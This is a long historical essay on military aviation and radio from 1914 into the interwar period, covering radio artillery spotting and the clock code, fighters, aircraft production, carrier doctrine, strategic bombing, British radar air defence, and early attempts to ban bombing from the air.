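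On 24 September 1914, during the battle of the Aisne, Lieutenants Donald Lewis and Baron James directed a battery by radio from the air. Their log began at 4.02 in the afternoon with a shell that had fallen "a very little short". At 4.15 they reported shots over the target and a little to the left, and at 4.22 they reported, "You have them". The commander of II Corps watched an aeroplane directing guns under heavy fire and praised the work in a telegram that day. Other commanders soon wanted the same help, but the Flying Corps had only two aircraft with radio.

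### The squared map and the clock code

The log also showed that the observers needed more exact language. "A little left" could mean 20 yards or 100, and they had no quick way to tell a battery which target they meant. *The War in the Air*, the British official history (Jones, 1928), explains that soldiers normally described a place by referring to the lettering on a printed map, such as "under the P in COMPIEGNE". Such descriptions were too clumsy and vague for Morse.

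Lewis had drawn numbered squares in ink on two copies of a map, one for himself and one for the battery. He showed his copy to a staff officer, who took the idea to the army's map section. The section printed squared maps on which a few letters and numbers identified any point to within a few yards. Airmen and gunners were using them by October 1914, and soon every branch of the army wanted them.

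The next improvement was a way to report each shot. At a conference of gunners and airmen in January 1915, the gunners preferred to keep "left", "right", "short" and "over". James suggested using the hours of a clock. On 25 January Lewis wrote to his squadron commander with a fuller scheme, which the Flying Corps adopted after some changes as the clock code. The observer imagined a clock face centred on the target, with twelve o'clock to the north and lettered rings around it:

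| Ring | Y | Z | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target (yards) | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |

"C9" therefore meant that the shell had landed about 200 yards west of the target. The observer could send the gunners this two-character report without knowing where the guns were.

The code worked only if everyone agreed which direction was twelve o'clock. Jordan finds that at first some crews took it to be straight ahead of the aeroplane. A crew flying west would have reported a shell that fell north of the target as "three o'clock", and the battery, taking twelve o'clock as north, would have thought it had fallen to the east. The army needed pamphlets and shared training to remove such errors.

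### Making the radio small enough

The first wartime aircraft radio sets weighed about 75 pounds and filled the observer's seat, so the pilot had to watch the shells and tap out Morse while flying alone. Up to 250 feet of aerial wire trailed behind the aircraft. If an enemy attacked, the pilot had to cut the wire because he could not wind it in quickly enough.

The sets were heavy partly because many officers wanted a long range, so that aircraft could send back reconnaissance reports once the armies were moving again. For artillery spotting, the signal had to reach only as far as the guns, so a weaker set would do. Late in 1914 engineers designed one, the Sterling transmitter, with a power of about 30 watts. By the autumn of 1915 they had reduced its weight to less than 20 pounds, which left room for the observer to fly again.

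Patton (2026), in *Weapons of War*, dates the radio set's first use to Gallipoli in 1915, while Marconi Heritage dates it to the battle of Neuve Chapelle in France in March 1915. The two sources probably refer to different services, the naval air arm at Gallipoli and the Flying Corps in France. The Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, reports that about 600 aircraft received the set during 1915 and that manufacturers eventually made nearly 4,000. Other armies used cruder methods. Scientific American's *Aircraft Communication, 1915* describes French smoke signals and a German lamp that flashed Morse, both of which lighter radios made obsolete in 1916.

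Until 1917, aircraft could send radio signals but not receive them, so the men on the ground replied with strips of cloth or a lamp. Each battery had one or two radio operators from the Flying Corps, who put up a 30-foot mast near the guns and had to pick out their own aeroplane's signals from those of others nearby. German shells often brought the mast down, and the operator had to go out and mend it. The operators suffered more than 400 casualties a year on average.

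Voice radio took longer. A British team demonstrated speech between the ground and an aeroplane in mid-1916, but aircraft did not carry suitable equipment until about two years later.

### Training the gunners and the airmen

In December 1914 the Flying Corps put its radio aircraft into a squadron of their own, No. 9, which lent them to the army as needed. Its headquarters began as a tent in a gravel pit with two operators and a few repairers. Demand grew so fast that within four months the Flying Corps had broken up the squadron and begun giving each of its other squadrons a flight of radio aircraft. A new No. 9 Squadron in England became the Corps's first radio school at home.

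The British first used the clock code in a major battle on 10 March 1915, at Neuve Chapelle. By then, airmen had helped the guns find the range of most of the known German batteries. They had also photographed the German trenches, and each corps received about 1,500 copies of a map drawn from the pictures. Some gunners still ignored the airmen's corrections, and the army commander, Sir Douglas Haig, told them he would not tolerate "early Victorian methods". The British took the village but stalled in front of strong points that had been empty until the fighting began and so did not stand out in the photographs. Bad weather kept the airmen from directing fire onto them.

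The system worked well in small actions but broke down on the Somme in July 1916. The pilot Cecil Lewis recorded radioing the positions of many active German batteries and getting no response from the British guns. General Sir Henry Horne complained that autumn, "We have begun at the wrong end", because the Flying Corps had taken airmen with little or no artillery training and expected them to direct artillery fire. Horne and General Sir Henry Rawlinson wanted the artillery to take over the work.

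Hugh Trenchard, who commanded the Flying Corps in France, answered that the gunners were also at fault. Squadrons stayed with the same army corps for long periods, while batteries moved from one corps to another and often did not contact the airmen when they arrived. Both complaints had merit and called for much the same remedy. Early in 1917 the Flying Corps lengthened its courses for aircrew and issued standard procedures, and results had improved by the middle of the year. On 12 October 1917, during the fighting at Passchendaele, airmen sent 124 calls for artillery fire on targets they had seen, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford.

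| Step | Date | Time since the first shoot by radio |
|---|---|---|
| First shoot by radio in battle | 24 September 1914 | — |
| Squared maps in use | October 1914 | weeks |
| Lewis proposes his clock code | 25 January 1915 | 4 months |
| Clock code in a major battle | 10 March 1915 | 5½ months |
| Set weighs less than 20 pounds | autumn 1915 | about 1 year |
| Co-operation breaks down on the Somme | 1 July 1916 | 21 months |
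| Longer training and standard procedures | early 1917 | about 2⅓ years |
| Good results across the front | mid-1917 | about 2¾ years |

The first two improvements came from a few officers who flew, knew the gunners and could test an idea within days. The later ones required thousands of people in a rapidly growing army to follow the same procedures. By June 1917 the British were also locating three-quarters of German gun positions from the sound and flash of their firing, which worked even when airmen could not see them. By the summer of 1918 they could find nearly every German battery before an attack.

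### Fighters against spotters

From the summer of 1915, the Germans attacked the spotters with a monoplane built by the Dutch designer Anthony Fokker. Its machine gun fired forward between the propeller blades, and an interrupter gear stopped the gun whenever a blade was in the way, so the pilot could aim by pointing the whole aeroplane. The Fokker was otherwise fairly mediocre, but British reconnaissance aircraft had no good defence against it.

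The British did not yet have a satisfactory interrupter gear, so they used fighters with the engine behind the pilot, or mounted a gun above the upper wing, where the pilot might have to stand up to reload it. By the middle of 1916 they had fighters with interrupter gears, but catching up had taken about a year. Better German fighters had already begun to arrive, and British losses were so heavy in April 1917 that airmen called it "Bloody April". By the end of May, British spotters could again work with much less danger.

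Allies also learned from each other's mistakes. When the Germans attacked Verdun in February 1916, French troops demanded aircraft overhead to protect them. The French air service switched to defensive patrols and found that more German aircraft got through. Trenchard took this as proof that fighters should attack far behind the German lines, and set out the policy in writing that September. Jordan judges that the policy mostly worked, because German spotters could rarely fly over British lines in safety. But he finds Trenchard slow to notice how many losses it caused. The deeper the British flew, the more time the Germans had to gain height and choose when to fight.

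Combat did much less to improve bombing. A British review of 141 attacks on railway stations between March and June 1915 found that three had succeeded. In August 1918, the British bombed the bridges over the Somme to cut off the retreating Germans, but lost more than 70 aircraft with disappointing results. Their bombers still lacked the accuracy to hit a bridge and bombs heavy enough to wreck one. An artillery spotter, by contrast, could see where each shell fell and correct the next one within minutes.

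### A hundred and forty-five thousand aeroplanes

The countries at war built more than 145,000 aircraft and 200,000 engines in total, according to slides from OLLI at George Mason University. Germany built more than 40,000 aircraft and Russia only about 5,000, since Russian industry was breaking down by 1917. At the end of the war, France had 3,222 combat aircraft on the Western Front, about 23 times the number it had mobilised in 1914, and Germany had 2,709 at the front, about 12 times its 1914 number. The slides list the French force as the world's largest, but they also list 4,000 combat aircraft at the start of 1919 for the Royal Air Force, which had absorbed the Flying Corps. The British figure probably includes aircraft outside the Western Front, which the French figure leaves out.

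These forces were small compared with the number of aircraft built, because aeroplanes did not last long. On 28 December 1914 a single storm wrecked 30 British machines in France, 16 of them beyond repair. Others crashed, wore out or became too slow to survive at the front, and many never left the training schools. The slides list 3,126 German aircraft destroyed, a small fraction of those built. They give French deaths as about 3,500 in action and 2,000 in accidents. The rapid turnover was expensive, but because an air force replaced most of its equipment every year or so, it could bring in a better design without scrapping a fleet.

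The output of photographs grew even faster. Jordan reports that British units had made about 540,000 prints by the end of 1916. They made at least 5.9 million in 1918 alone.

### The price of transmitting

Overhearing Russian radio messages before Tannenberg was an early example of signals intelligence, the practice of learning about an enemy by intercepting, locating or decoding its transmissions. Fear of it was one reason most armies distrusted radio in 1914.

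Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables in August 1914, so Germany had to rely on radio to reach ships and countries overseas. The British then attacked German radio stations in Africa and the Pacific. They also listened from Mombasa to German radio traffic from Lake Victoria.

The German navy did use a codebook, but the British had a copy. Tworek writes that they already had it when war broke out. By the more usual account, the Russians recovered one from a German cruiser that ran aground in the Baltic in August 1914, and sent it to London in October. The Admiralty set up a decoding section called Room 40, which read German naval orders in January 1915 in time to have British battle cruisers waiting at the Dogger Bank.

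The usual cycle, in which one side gained an advantage and the other soon responded, broke down in codebreaking. A pilot knew at once that an enemy had a better gun, but the Germans could not see Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, at work. They changed the keys to the code but kept using the compromised codebook until 1917. Secrecy let the British keep their advantage for years, far longer than either side kept the lead in fighters.

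Protecting messages also made radio less useful, because coding and decoding took time and units that kept silent lost the benefit of having it. On the Somme in 1916, the British army relied mainly on buried telephone lines and turned to its trench radios when shells had cut the lines.

### What American money could buy

Orville Wright wrote in December 1916 that the two sides were about equal in the air, so neither could win, and that the war would last years unless the Allies gained overwhelming superiority. The United States entered the war four months later, still without a modern air force. In May 1917 the French premier asked it to have 4,500 aircraft at the front for the 1918 campaign. That July Congress voted $640 million for military aviation, 2,560 times the Army's aviation budget for the year that began in July 1914.

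The money produced quick results where Americans already had a design or knew how to make something in quantity. They built thousands of Curtiss JN-4s, a slow two-seater designed before the country entered the war, and more than 95 per cent of new American pilots learned to fly on it. More than 8,000 men completed basic flying training in the United States. Two engineers sketched the Liberty engine in a few days in a Washington hotel, and the first one ran in July 1917. Car makers and other firms had built more than 13,000 by the armistice of November 1918.

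Combat aircraft were much harder. The Americans had no modern design of their own, so they chose the DH-4, a British two-seat bomber that had entered service in France in March 1917. Engineers had to redraw it for the Liberty engine and American factories. American-built DH-4s first flew over the German lines in August 1918, 17 months after the type entered service. When the war ended, the Army had 45 squadrons at the front with 740 aeroplanes, most of them built in France.

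The programme might have looked better if the war had lasted into 1919, because production was still rising. But more money in 1917 would not have put many more American fighters at the front in 1918. A factory needed fixed drawings, tools and trained workers before it could produce in quantity. Setting it up took about a year, and fighters could become outdated in that time. The Americans largely left single-seat fighters to European manufacturers, who were close enough to the front to hear from pilots what needed changing.

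## How new organisations and doctrine formed, 1918 to 1941

By the end of the First World War, every major power was willing to buy aircraft. Officers disagreed about what aircraft should do in the next war and who should command them, and the argument lasted longer than aeroplanes had existed by 1918.

The war had settled the questions that could be tested in combat. An artillery observer, for example, knew within minutes whether his corrections had worked. The questions still open after 1918 were whether aircraft could sink a fleet at sea or bomb a country into surrender. The aircraft of that year could do neither, but designers kept improving them, so a fair judgement in 1922 could be wrong by 1935. Governments also saw little reason to hurry. Through the 1920s Britain's Cabinet told its forces to expect no war for ten years, and it repeatedly restarted the ten-year period. Any answer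 would also move money and commands from one group of officers to another.

### Three homes for military aviation

Britain created the Royal Air Force (RAF) on 1 April 1918, after German bombers raided London in daylight the previous summer. The new service absorbed the army's Flying Corps and the navy's air service. The navy handed over about 2,500 aircraft and 55,000 men, according to *The Development of Sea-Air Co-operation*, a chapter of the British official history (Roskill, 1954).

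Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, who had led American air units in France, wanted the United States to create a separate air force. Many Army airmen agreed with him, but the U.S. Naval Institute notes that naval aviators cared most about getting aircraft carriers. In 1925 a presidential inquiry, the Morrow Board, recommended leaving aviation with the Army and the Navy, and Congress accepted its advice the following year.

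| | Royal Air Force | US Army Air Service (Air Corps from 1926) | US Navy Bureau of Aeronautics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | Separate service from 1918 | Branch of the Army | Bureau inside the Navy from 1921 |
| **Money** | Air Ministry had its own budget; the Admiralty paid for naval aircraft | War Department weighed aviation against the ground forces | Bureau drew up the Navy's aviation budget |
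| **Promotion** | RAF promoted its own officers | Army promoted fliers alongside other officers | Navy promoted fliers, with some influence from the bureau |
| **Experiments** | RAF controlled aircraft and training, including the navy's | Air arm ran its own schools and tests | Bureau, Naval War College and fleet shared the work |

The compromise of 1926 gave the Army's fliers less than they had hoped for. The U.S. Air Force's *1926 -- The U.S. Army Air Corps Act* explains that the law renamed the Air Service, added an assistant secretary of war for aviation and required qualified fliers to command flying units. But the air arm's place in the War Department stayed essentially the same. Its officers kept arguing for independence, and their best argument was strategic bombing, which did not depend on ground forces.

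The Navy's bureau had fewer reasons to quarrel with its parent service. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes it as both a powerful office and the main obstacle to a single American air force. The bureau set requirements for new aircraft, trained aviators and paid for better engines, then invited private firms to design aeroplanes around them. Nearly all its senior officers could fly, and after their time in Washington they returned to the fleet, where they had to use what they had bought.

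### Learning to use a carrier without a war

In February 1921, before the US Navy had any aircraft carriers, Rear Admiral William Sims told a congressional committee that he regarded the aeroplane as "a fundamental weapon". Sims ran the Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island, where the Navy educated officers for high command. *'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021) recounts that a congressman asked him whether most officers shared his view. Sims would not guess, but he planned a war game in which half his students would have a fleet rich in carriers and the other half a fleet of battleships.

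Players moved model ships with the speed, strength and gunnery of real ones. The games suggested that a carrier's power came in pulses. A battleship could keep firing, but a carrier launched one wave of aircraft and then had to recover, refuel and rearm them. The side that launched the most aircraft first, and aimed them at the enemy's carriers, therefore had a large advantage. A game could mislead, since its results depended on its rules. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, finds that the college guarded against this by exchanging data with aviators and the bureau, and by correcting its rules after exercises at sea.

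In 1925, Captain Joseph Reeves took the idea from Newport to the Navy's first carrier, the Langley, a converted coal ship whose pilots were used to a clear deck for each landing. Reeves had crews push each aircraft forward after it landed and raise a wire barrier behind it, so that the next could land at once. Naval Gazing (2024), a naval history blog, puts the interval between landings with this method at about 30 seconds. British crews, who took each aircraft below before the next one landed, needed about five minutes in the mid-1920s. At those rates, 20 aircraft would take ten minutes to land on an American carrier and 100 minutes on a British one.

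Pilots thought the American method was dangerous because anyone who missed the arresting wires could no longer fly off and try again. In June 1926 the bureau reported that the barrier had kept landing aircraft from hitting parked ones. Reeves's methods became the basis for all American carrier flying.

Officers also needed to believe that flying would not end their careers. In the early 1920s naval aviators complained that they had few chances to command. Congress then reserved command of carriers for officers with an aviation qualification. Van Tol dates the law to 1925, the year of the Morrow Board, but the official chronology that HistoryCentral reproduces gives 24 June 1926. Aviation observers were eligible as well as pilots, which let in older officers such as Reeves, who had qualified as an observer as a captain. Aviation therefore gained senior supporters without waiting 20 years for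 its young pilots to rise. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who headed the bureau from 1921 until his death in 1933, could protect such officers when an experiment went badly.

The new carriers Lexington and Saratoga, each able to carry more than 80 aircraft, joined a fleet exercise for the first time in January 1929. Reeves, by then a rear admiral, was on the side attacking the Panama Canal. He wanted to approach by a roundabout route, but the Navy could not afford the fuel to send the destroyers that way, so the Saratoga went with one cruiser. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes how the ship began launching 70 aircraft before dawn, 140 miles from the canal. The aircraft reached two sets of locks at about seven o'clock, and the umpires ruled the canal out of action.

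Then defending battleships came upon the Saratoga in fog, and a submarine fired torpedoes at it. The umpires declared the Saratoga sunk both times. Battleships had also caught the Lexington at close range after emerging from a squall, and the umpires spared it only to keep it in the exercise. Admiral William Pratt, who commanded the attackers, thought attacking the canal was worth losing a carrier. The commander of the whole fleet worried about how easily both carriers had run into danger, and the exercise supported both views.

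During the 1930s the best tactics of the 1920s became fleet doctrine, but the Navy did not work out how to use several carriers together. It had too few carriers to practise with, and van Tol is puzzled to find no sign that the War College gamed the problem, even though Reeves was then commanding the US Fleet. Admiral Ernest King was still warning against sustained carrier strikes in 1939 (Jones 2026, *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*). In the battles of 1942, carriers fought singly or in loose pairs with improvised communications. The Pacific Fleet issued common doctrine for mixing and regrouping its ships in mid-1943, 21 years after the Langley entered service.

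### A navy with somebody else's aircraft

In 1918 the Royal Navy led the world in carriers. Under a 1924 agreement, it paid for its aircraft and decided which types it wanted and how many, while the Air Ministry supplied them. More than half the pilots were naval officers who also held RAF rank. Aircrews came under naval discipline on a ship and RAF discipline on land. The arrangement left the Admiralty without an equivalent of Moffett to argue for naval aviation, and ambitious RAF officers had better career prospects in bombers.

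The RAF opposed larger air groups on carriers because it would have had to provide the aircraft, and this affected what the Royal Navy learned. With so few aircraft aboard, British crews had little need for faster landings and admirals had little reason to imagine large attacks. Roskill lists 189 aircraft on the six carriers in service around the outbreak of war in 1939. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga could together carry more than 160. Under British doctrine in 1939, aircraft were to find the enemy, slow him down so that the big guns could catch him, correct the guns' fire and help protect the fleet.

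The navy shares the blame with the RAF. The Admiralty provided so little money that the Fleet Air Arm, the carriers' air units, gained only 18 aircraft from the start of 1929 to the end of 1932. Naval officers themselves disagreed about the value of carrier aircraft well into the 1930s. Lockhart (2018), in *Naval Aviation Development in World War II*, criticises the Fleet Air Arm for insisting on a second crewman in its fighters, which made them slower. But he traces such choices to the separation, which had left the navy with senior officers who knew little about flying.

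Land-based aircraft suffered too. The RAF's Coastal Command was supposed to watch the North Sea for German warships, but its standard aeroplane, the Anson, could not reach Norway on the planned patrol line. The Royal Navy had to cover the last 60 miles with submarines.

In July 1937 the government returned carrier aircraft to the Admiralty, which took full control in May 1939. War began four months later, before new recruits had finished training, and about 2,000 RAF men were still serving with the navy at the end of 1940. The navy turned to the United States for good aircraft. Hone and colleagues report that only 12 of the 124 British carrier aircraft in one attack on Sumatra in January 1945 were British-made. By then American factories could build far more aircraft than British ones, so divided control explains only some of that dependence.

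Dave Lewis, a retired American vice admiral, compares the three arrangements in *Learning to Fly* (Lewis, 2026). He argues that the US Army and the RAF ran innovation from the centre and met resistance, whereas the US Navy spread learning among its ships, schools and engineers. He recommends the Navy's approach for artificial intelligence. But a Navy bureau controlled the budget, requirements and training, so "distributed" is an odd description. The more important difference was that American naval fliers and the admirals who needed them belonged to the same service and went to the same exercises.

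Japan also left carrier aircraft with its navy. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) judges the Japanese the most perceptive of the three carrier navies and the British the least, though it finds that all three underestimated air power. Geography may partly explain these differences, because the Americans and Japanese expected to fight across an ocean, far from airfields, while the British were most likely to fight in narrower seas.

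### The bombing theory that peacetime could not test

The RAF's strongest claim to independence was a mission that neither the army nor the navy could perform. Hugh Trenchard, who led it from 1919 to the end of 1929, held that bombers could decide a war by attacking the enemy's homeland, damaging industry and, more importantly, breaking the population's will to continue. Horwood and Price liken the RAF's staff college to a monastery that taught this as settled truth and took little interest in how crews would do it.

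In peacetime the RAF did far too little to test whether its crews could find a darkened town and hit a factory in it, though no exercise could have shown how people would behave after weeks of bombing. Mitchell was also too fond of demonstrations. In 1921 his bombers sank the Ostfriesland, an anchored German battleship, to great publicity. The US Navy had wanted to use the test to inspect bomb damage, but Mitchell prevented this by bombing past the agreed stopping point.

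In the Second World War, the practical problems of bombing emerged first. On 18 December 1939 the RAF lost 12 of 22 bombers in a daylight attack near Wilhelmshaven, and it soon switched mainly to night bombing. In August 1941 a civil servant, D. M. Butt, compared crews' reports with about 650 photographs taken during raids. About one in three of the aircraft whose crews said they had attacked the target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the figure was one in ten.

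American airmen made a different mistake with equal confidence. The Air Corps Tactical School, in Alabama, taught that heavily armed bombers flying in formation could reach their targets by day without fighters to protect them. On 14 October 1943 the Germans shot down 60 of the 291 bombers sent to Schweinfurt. The airmen had become dogmatic while the Air Corps was still part of the Army, perhaps because they wanted an independent service.

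Bombing did not make British or German civilians force their governments to surrender, and German arms production rose until the middle of 1944, though less than it would have without the raids. Long-range American fighters wore down the German air force from the spring of 1944, and attacks on oil plants and railways then crippled Germany's ability to fight. Trenchard's defenders can fairly say that there were too few bombers in 1939 to test his theory. But he had promised a way to avoid a long war on land, and by the time the Allies had enough bombers, their armies were already fighting one. Japan surrendered in August 1945 after two atomic bombs, but also after a naval blockade and a Soviet attack, so its defeat does not settle whether his theory was right either.

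### Radios in tanks and in the US Army

A tank commander could see little through his slits and hear nothing over the engine, so without radio he had to follow flags or the tank in front. In 1931 Brigadier Charles Broad manoeuvred a British tank brigade on Salisbury Plain largely by radio. The German officer Heinz Guderian, who had served with radio units in 1914, wanted a radio in every tank. By May 1940 most German tanks had at least a receiver, and their unit leaders could transmit.

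Most French tanks had no radio, although France could easily have made the sets. French doctrine spread many tanks among the infantry and moved them forward in planned stages, which left commanders with few urgent orders to give. Senior officers preferred the telephone because an enemy could not easily overhear it. German doctrine required tank units to change direction during a battle, which they could not do without radio, so the German army bought the sets.

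The Germans' radios helped them concentrate against French tanks that often had thicker armour and better guns. It is hard to say how much difference the radios made, because many French tank commanders had to load and fire the gun themselves and the Germans had far more air support. The British were also defeated in 1940, although their tanks generally carried radios.

The US Army had laboratories and schools for radio between the wars but little money to equip its troops. Its Signal Corps ran communications for divisions and larger formations, while infantry, cavalry and artillery regiments ran their own. The Signal Corps trained its specialists at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey, and the other branches trained theirs. Each branch also asked for radio sets to suit its own needs, so the Fort Monmouth engineers had to spread a small budget over many designs. From 1925 the Army organised amateur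 radio operators as an inexpensive reserve.

This arrangement produced good prototypes but few radios. Fort Monmouth had a portable voice set, an early "walkie-talkie", by the late 1930s, but the Army could not afford many until it began to rearm in 1940. It then chose frequency modulation for its tank radios. This method carries speech as small changes in a signal's frequency instead of its strength, so it is less affected by an engine's electrical noise. The inventor Edwin Armstrong had developed it outside the Army, and American police cars were already using it.

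### Radio and radar in British air defence

Radar locates distant objects by the radio waves they reflect. *From radio to radar* (1996) describes how the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated such a device to shipping companies in 1904. It could detect objects up to about five kilometres away, but nobody bought it, partly because ships could already communicate by wireless telegraphy. In the 1930s Britain feared German bombers, which gave it a more pressing use for the idea. In February 1935 British scientists detected an aeroplane about eight miles away from the BBC transmitter signal it reflected. When war began four and a half years later, about 20 radar stations covered the coast.

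The RAF started working out how to use radar before it had radar stations. In trials at Biggin Hill, south of London, in 1936, controllers received simulated radar reports and directed fighters towards bombers by radio. Henry Tizard, the scientist who chaired the government's air-defence committee, gave them a rule for setting the fighter's course. The controller drew a line on the map between fighter and bomber. If the bomber's course made an angle of, say, 40 degrees with that line, he sent the fighter at 40 degrees to it on the same side. The line and the two courses formed a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed would meet where the courses crossed.

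By the summer of 1940, radar operators telephoned their reports to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff combined conflicting ones into a single track for each raid. The coastal radars faced out to sea, so volunteers of the Observer Corps followed the raiders by eye and ear once they had crossed the coast. Controllers also had to know where their own fighters were, so a radio in the squadron sent out a tone for 14 seconds of every minute and ground stations took bearings on it. The controller then told the pilots by voice radio which way to fly. Fighter Command could therefore keep most of its aircraft on the ground until a raid was coming, instead of wearing out pilots and engines on constant patrols.

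This system is evidence that a separate air force could learn, since the RAF built it while still giving bombers priority. But the RAF needed outside pressure. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who had settled the Fleet Air Arm dispute that summer, pressed the Air Ministry to favour fighters, which were also cheaper than bombers. The Royal Navy soon adapted the system to ships, using radar and specially trained officers to direct its fighters against Italian aircraft in the Mediterranean. American observers reported on this, and Rear Admiral William Halsey tested the approach on the carrier Yorktown in the summer of 1941.

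By then the US Army had good radar in Hawaii but no comparable organisation to use it. Just after seven in the morning on 7 December 1941, two privates at a radar station on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre, where most of the staff had just gone off duty. The lieutenant who took the call assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California and told the privates not to worry. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began less than an hour later.

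## How states tried to limit air bombing and regulate radio, 1899 to 1934

In 1899, before anyone had flown an aeroplane, governments began arguing about what could lawfully be bombed from the air. They were still arguing between the wars, while airmen debated what bombers could achieve, and they gave up in 1934. Over the same years they also had to agree on rules for radio, which they found much easier.

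An arms-control window is the period when a military use is clear enough to define in a rule, but states do not yet value it so much that they refuse to give it up. Such a period can be dated for bombing because delegates to the talks often said how valuable they thought the weapon was.

### The balloon ban of 1899

Russia called the first Hague Peace Conference and proposed a permanent ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. In *Aerial Bombardment*, a legal history that draws heavily on the conference records, Royse (1928) argues that states accepted a ban because balloons were useless as bombers. A free balloon drifts with the wind and cannot return to where it started. When the Austrians sent small bomb-carrying balloons towards Venice in 1849, the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines, according to most accounts.

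Airships, which had engines and could steer, were more promising. A French one had flown in 1884, and Count Zeppelin was building his first. Russia had also tried to build one, but it failed while its builders were inflating it, and the designer took his next one to Germany. Royse suspects that Russia wanted to ban a weapon it could not build. The Dutch delegate, General den Beer Poortugael, argued for the ban on humanitarian grounds, saying he expected balloons to drop gas on troops.

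A sub-commission approved the permanent ban, with France, Britain and Romania voting against. Captain William Crozier, the American military delegate, then persuaded the conference to limit the ban to five years. He said the delegates had no experience of the weapons they were proposing to ban for ever. He was willing to prohibit a balloon that scattered bombs at random, but thought a steerable balloon might decide a battle by destroying only what mattered. The US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification had for some months been paying Langley to build an aeroplane, and Royse thinks this probably influenced Crozier, who later dealt with the Wrights as the Board's president.

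The final text, the International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899), also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase broad enough to include aeroplanes. Any state could withdraw on a year's notice.

Royse dates the end of the five-year ban to 1904, apparently counting from its signature in July 1899. But *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, on the legal website lagen.nu, gives 4 September 1900 as the day it took effect. By that count, the ban ended in September 1905, just as Russia and Japan were making peace. Both countries had accepted it, and neither had bombed the other from the air. But they had only balloons they could not steer, so their war provides little evidence about whether the ban restrained anyone.

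### The renewal of 1907

By the time the second Hague conference met in June 1907, the French and German armies had airships. French trials in 1905 had shown that an airship could drop bombs. The delegates were much less concerned with the aeroplane because its military value was still uncertain.

Belgium proposed renewing the ban. According to a newspaper cable of 8 August, *Peace Conference*, the British delegate Lord Reay argued that land and sea gave armed forces enough room to fight. Thirty states supported Belgium, though Germany would agree only if everyone else did. Five states, including France and Russia, voted against and nine abstained, so Germany's condition was not met. Royse cites a German jurist who considered the condition a polite refusal.

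Italy proposed instead that any balloon used in war be steerable and carry a military crew, and won that vote by 21 to 8. Delegates had agreed to ban bombing in 1899 partly because nobody could aim from a drifting balloon, but by 1907 most of those voting were prepared to accept it from a machine that a crew could steer. France wanted to treat air bombing like any other bombardment, so the conference added the words "by whatever means" to the existing rule against attacking undefended towns.

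The conference also renewed the ban until the end of a third peace conference, but only for states that chose to join. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) lists 27 states that signed, 15 of which later ratified it. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign.

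Britain and the United States had little to give up by agreeing to limit air bombing. The US Army did not yet have an airship or an aeroplane. Britain relied on its navy for protection, but warships could not stop an airship from crossing the Channel.

### How one outsider could release everyone

The renewed Declaration kept a clause from 1899 known as an all-participation clause. The ban applied only in a war between states that had accepted it, and it stopped binding any of them once a state that had not accepted it joined the war. For example, if Britain had gone to war with Belgium, neither could lawfully have dropped bombs on the other, because both had ratified. If Germany, which had not, had then joined Belgium's side, Britain could have bombed both countries. Without the clause, Britain would have had to refrain from bombing while German airships bombed London, and few governments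 would have accepted that risk.

The clause kept the Declaration from applying in the wars that followed. Italy had not signed it when its airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and the Ottoman Empire had signed but never ratified it. Germany, France and Russia were not parties to it in August 1914, so it never applied during the First World War.

The third peace conference never met, which left it unclear whether the Declaration was still in force. Garner (1924), in *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare*, thought it might still bind the states that had ratified it. *The Law of Air Warfare and the Trend Towards Total War* (1959) argues that it had probably lapsed, because states in 1907 had expected the next conference in about 1914. Ethiopia joined the Declaration on 2 August 1935. Italy, which had still not joined, invaded Ethiopia two months later and bombed it.

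Britain also relied on the clause, although in 1907 it had wanted to keep war out of the air. In a parliamentary exchange in March 1923, recorded in Hansard (1923), a member asked why Britain did not observe the ban at least against enemies that had no aircraft. Sir Samuel Hoare, the Air Secretary, replied that very few states had ratified the Declaration. He added that an enemy's lack of aircraft did not affect the right to bomb it.

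The ordinary rules on bombardment had slightly more effect, though only in court. One night in January 1916, a German airship bombed the Greek port of Salonica from about 10,000 feet and destroyed some coffee. In 1927 a Greek-German tribunal ruled that Germany had to compensate the coffee's owners, because the airship had attacked without the warning required by the rules for land warfare. Germany argued that an air raid depended on surprise. The tribunal replied that, if so, such raids were generally unlawful. It reached a similar decision in 1930 about a raid on Bucharest. Air forces on both sides ignored this reasoning in the Second World War.

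### Disarming Germany

The victors of the First World War could limit German aviation without Germany's consent. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having a military or naval air force, and the Allies took or destroyed about 15,000 of its aircraft. They also stopped German firms from building aeroplanes until May 1922. For the next four years they limited the speed, ceiling and load of German civil aircraft to keep them from being useful as bombers.

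German companies kept their designers busy by working abroad. Junkers built aircraft near Moscow and Dornier built them in Italy. From the mid-1920s until 1933, the German army secretly trained fighter crews and tested aircraft at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union. At home, airline crews gained experience flying long distances and at night, and gliding clubs taught beginners to fly. In March 1935, Germany announced that it had an air force again.

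The ban left Germany without an air force capable of fighting a major war for about 14 years. But it could not stop Germans from keeping up with aviation while the technology was advancing everywhere else. German governments also had little reason to observe the ban beyond what inspectors could enforce, since the victors had kept their own bombers.

### From the Washington conference to the Hague rules

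At the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, the main naval powers limited their battleships and the total tonnage of their aircraft carriers. They did not limit aircraft. Their experts concluded that such a limit was impracticable, largely because a country could use its civil aviation for war. Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy made the same point in his introduction to Royse's book, writing that without any military aircraft, the nation with the largest commercial air fleet could take command of the air.

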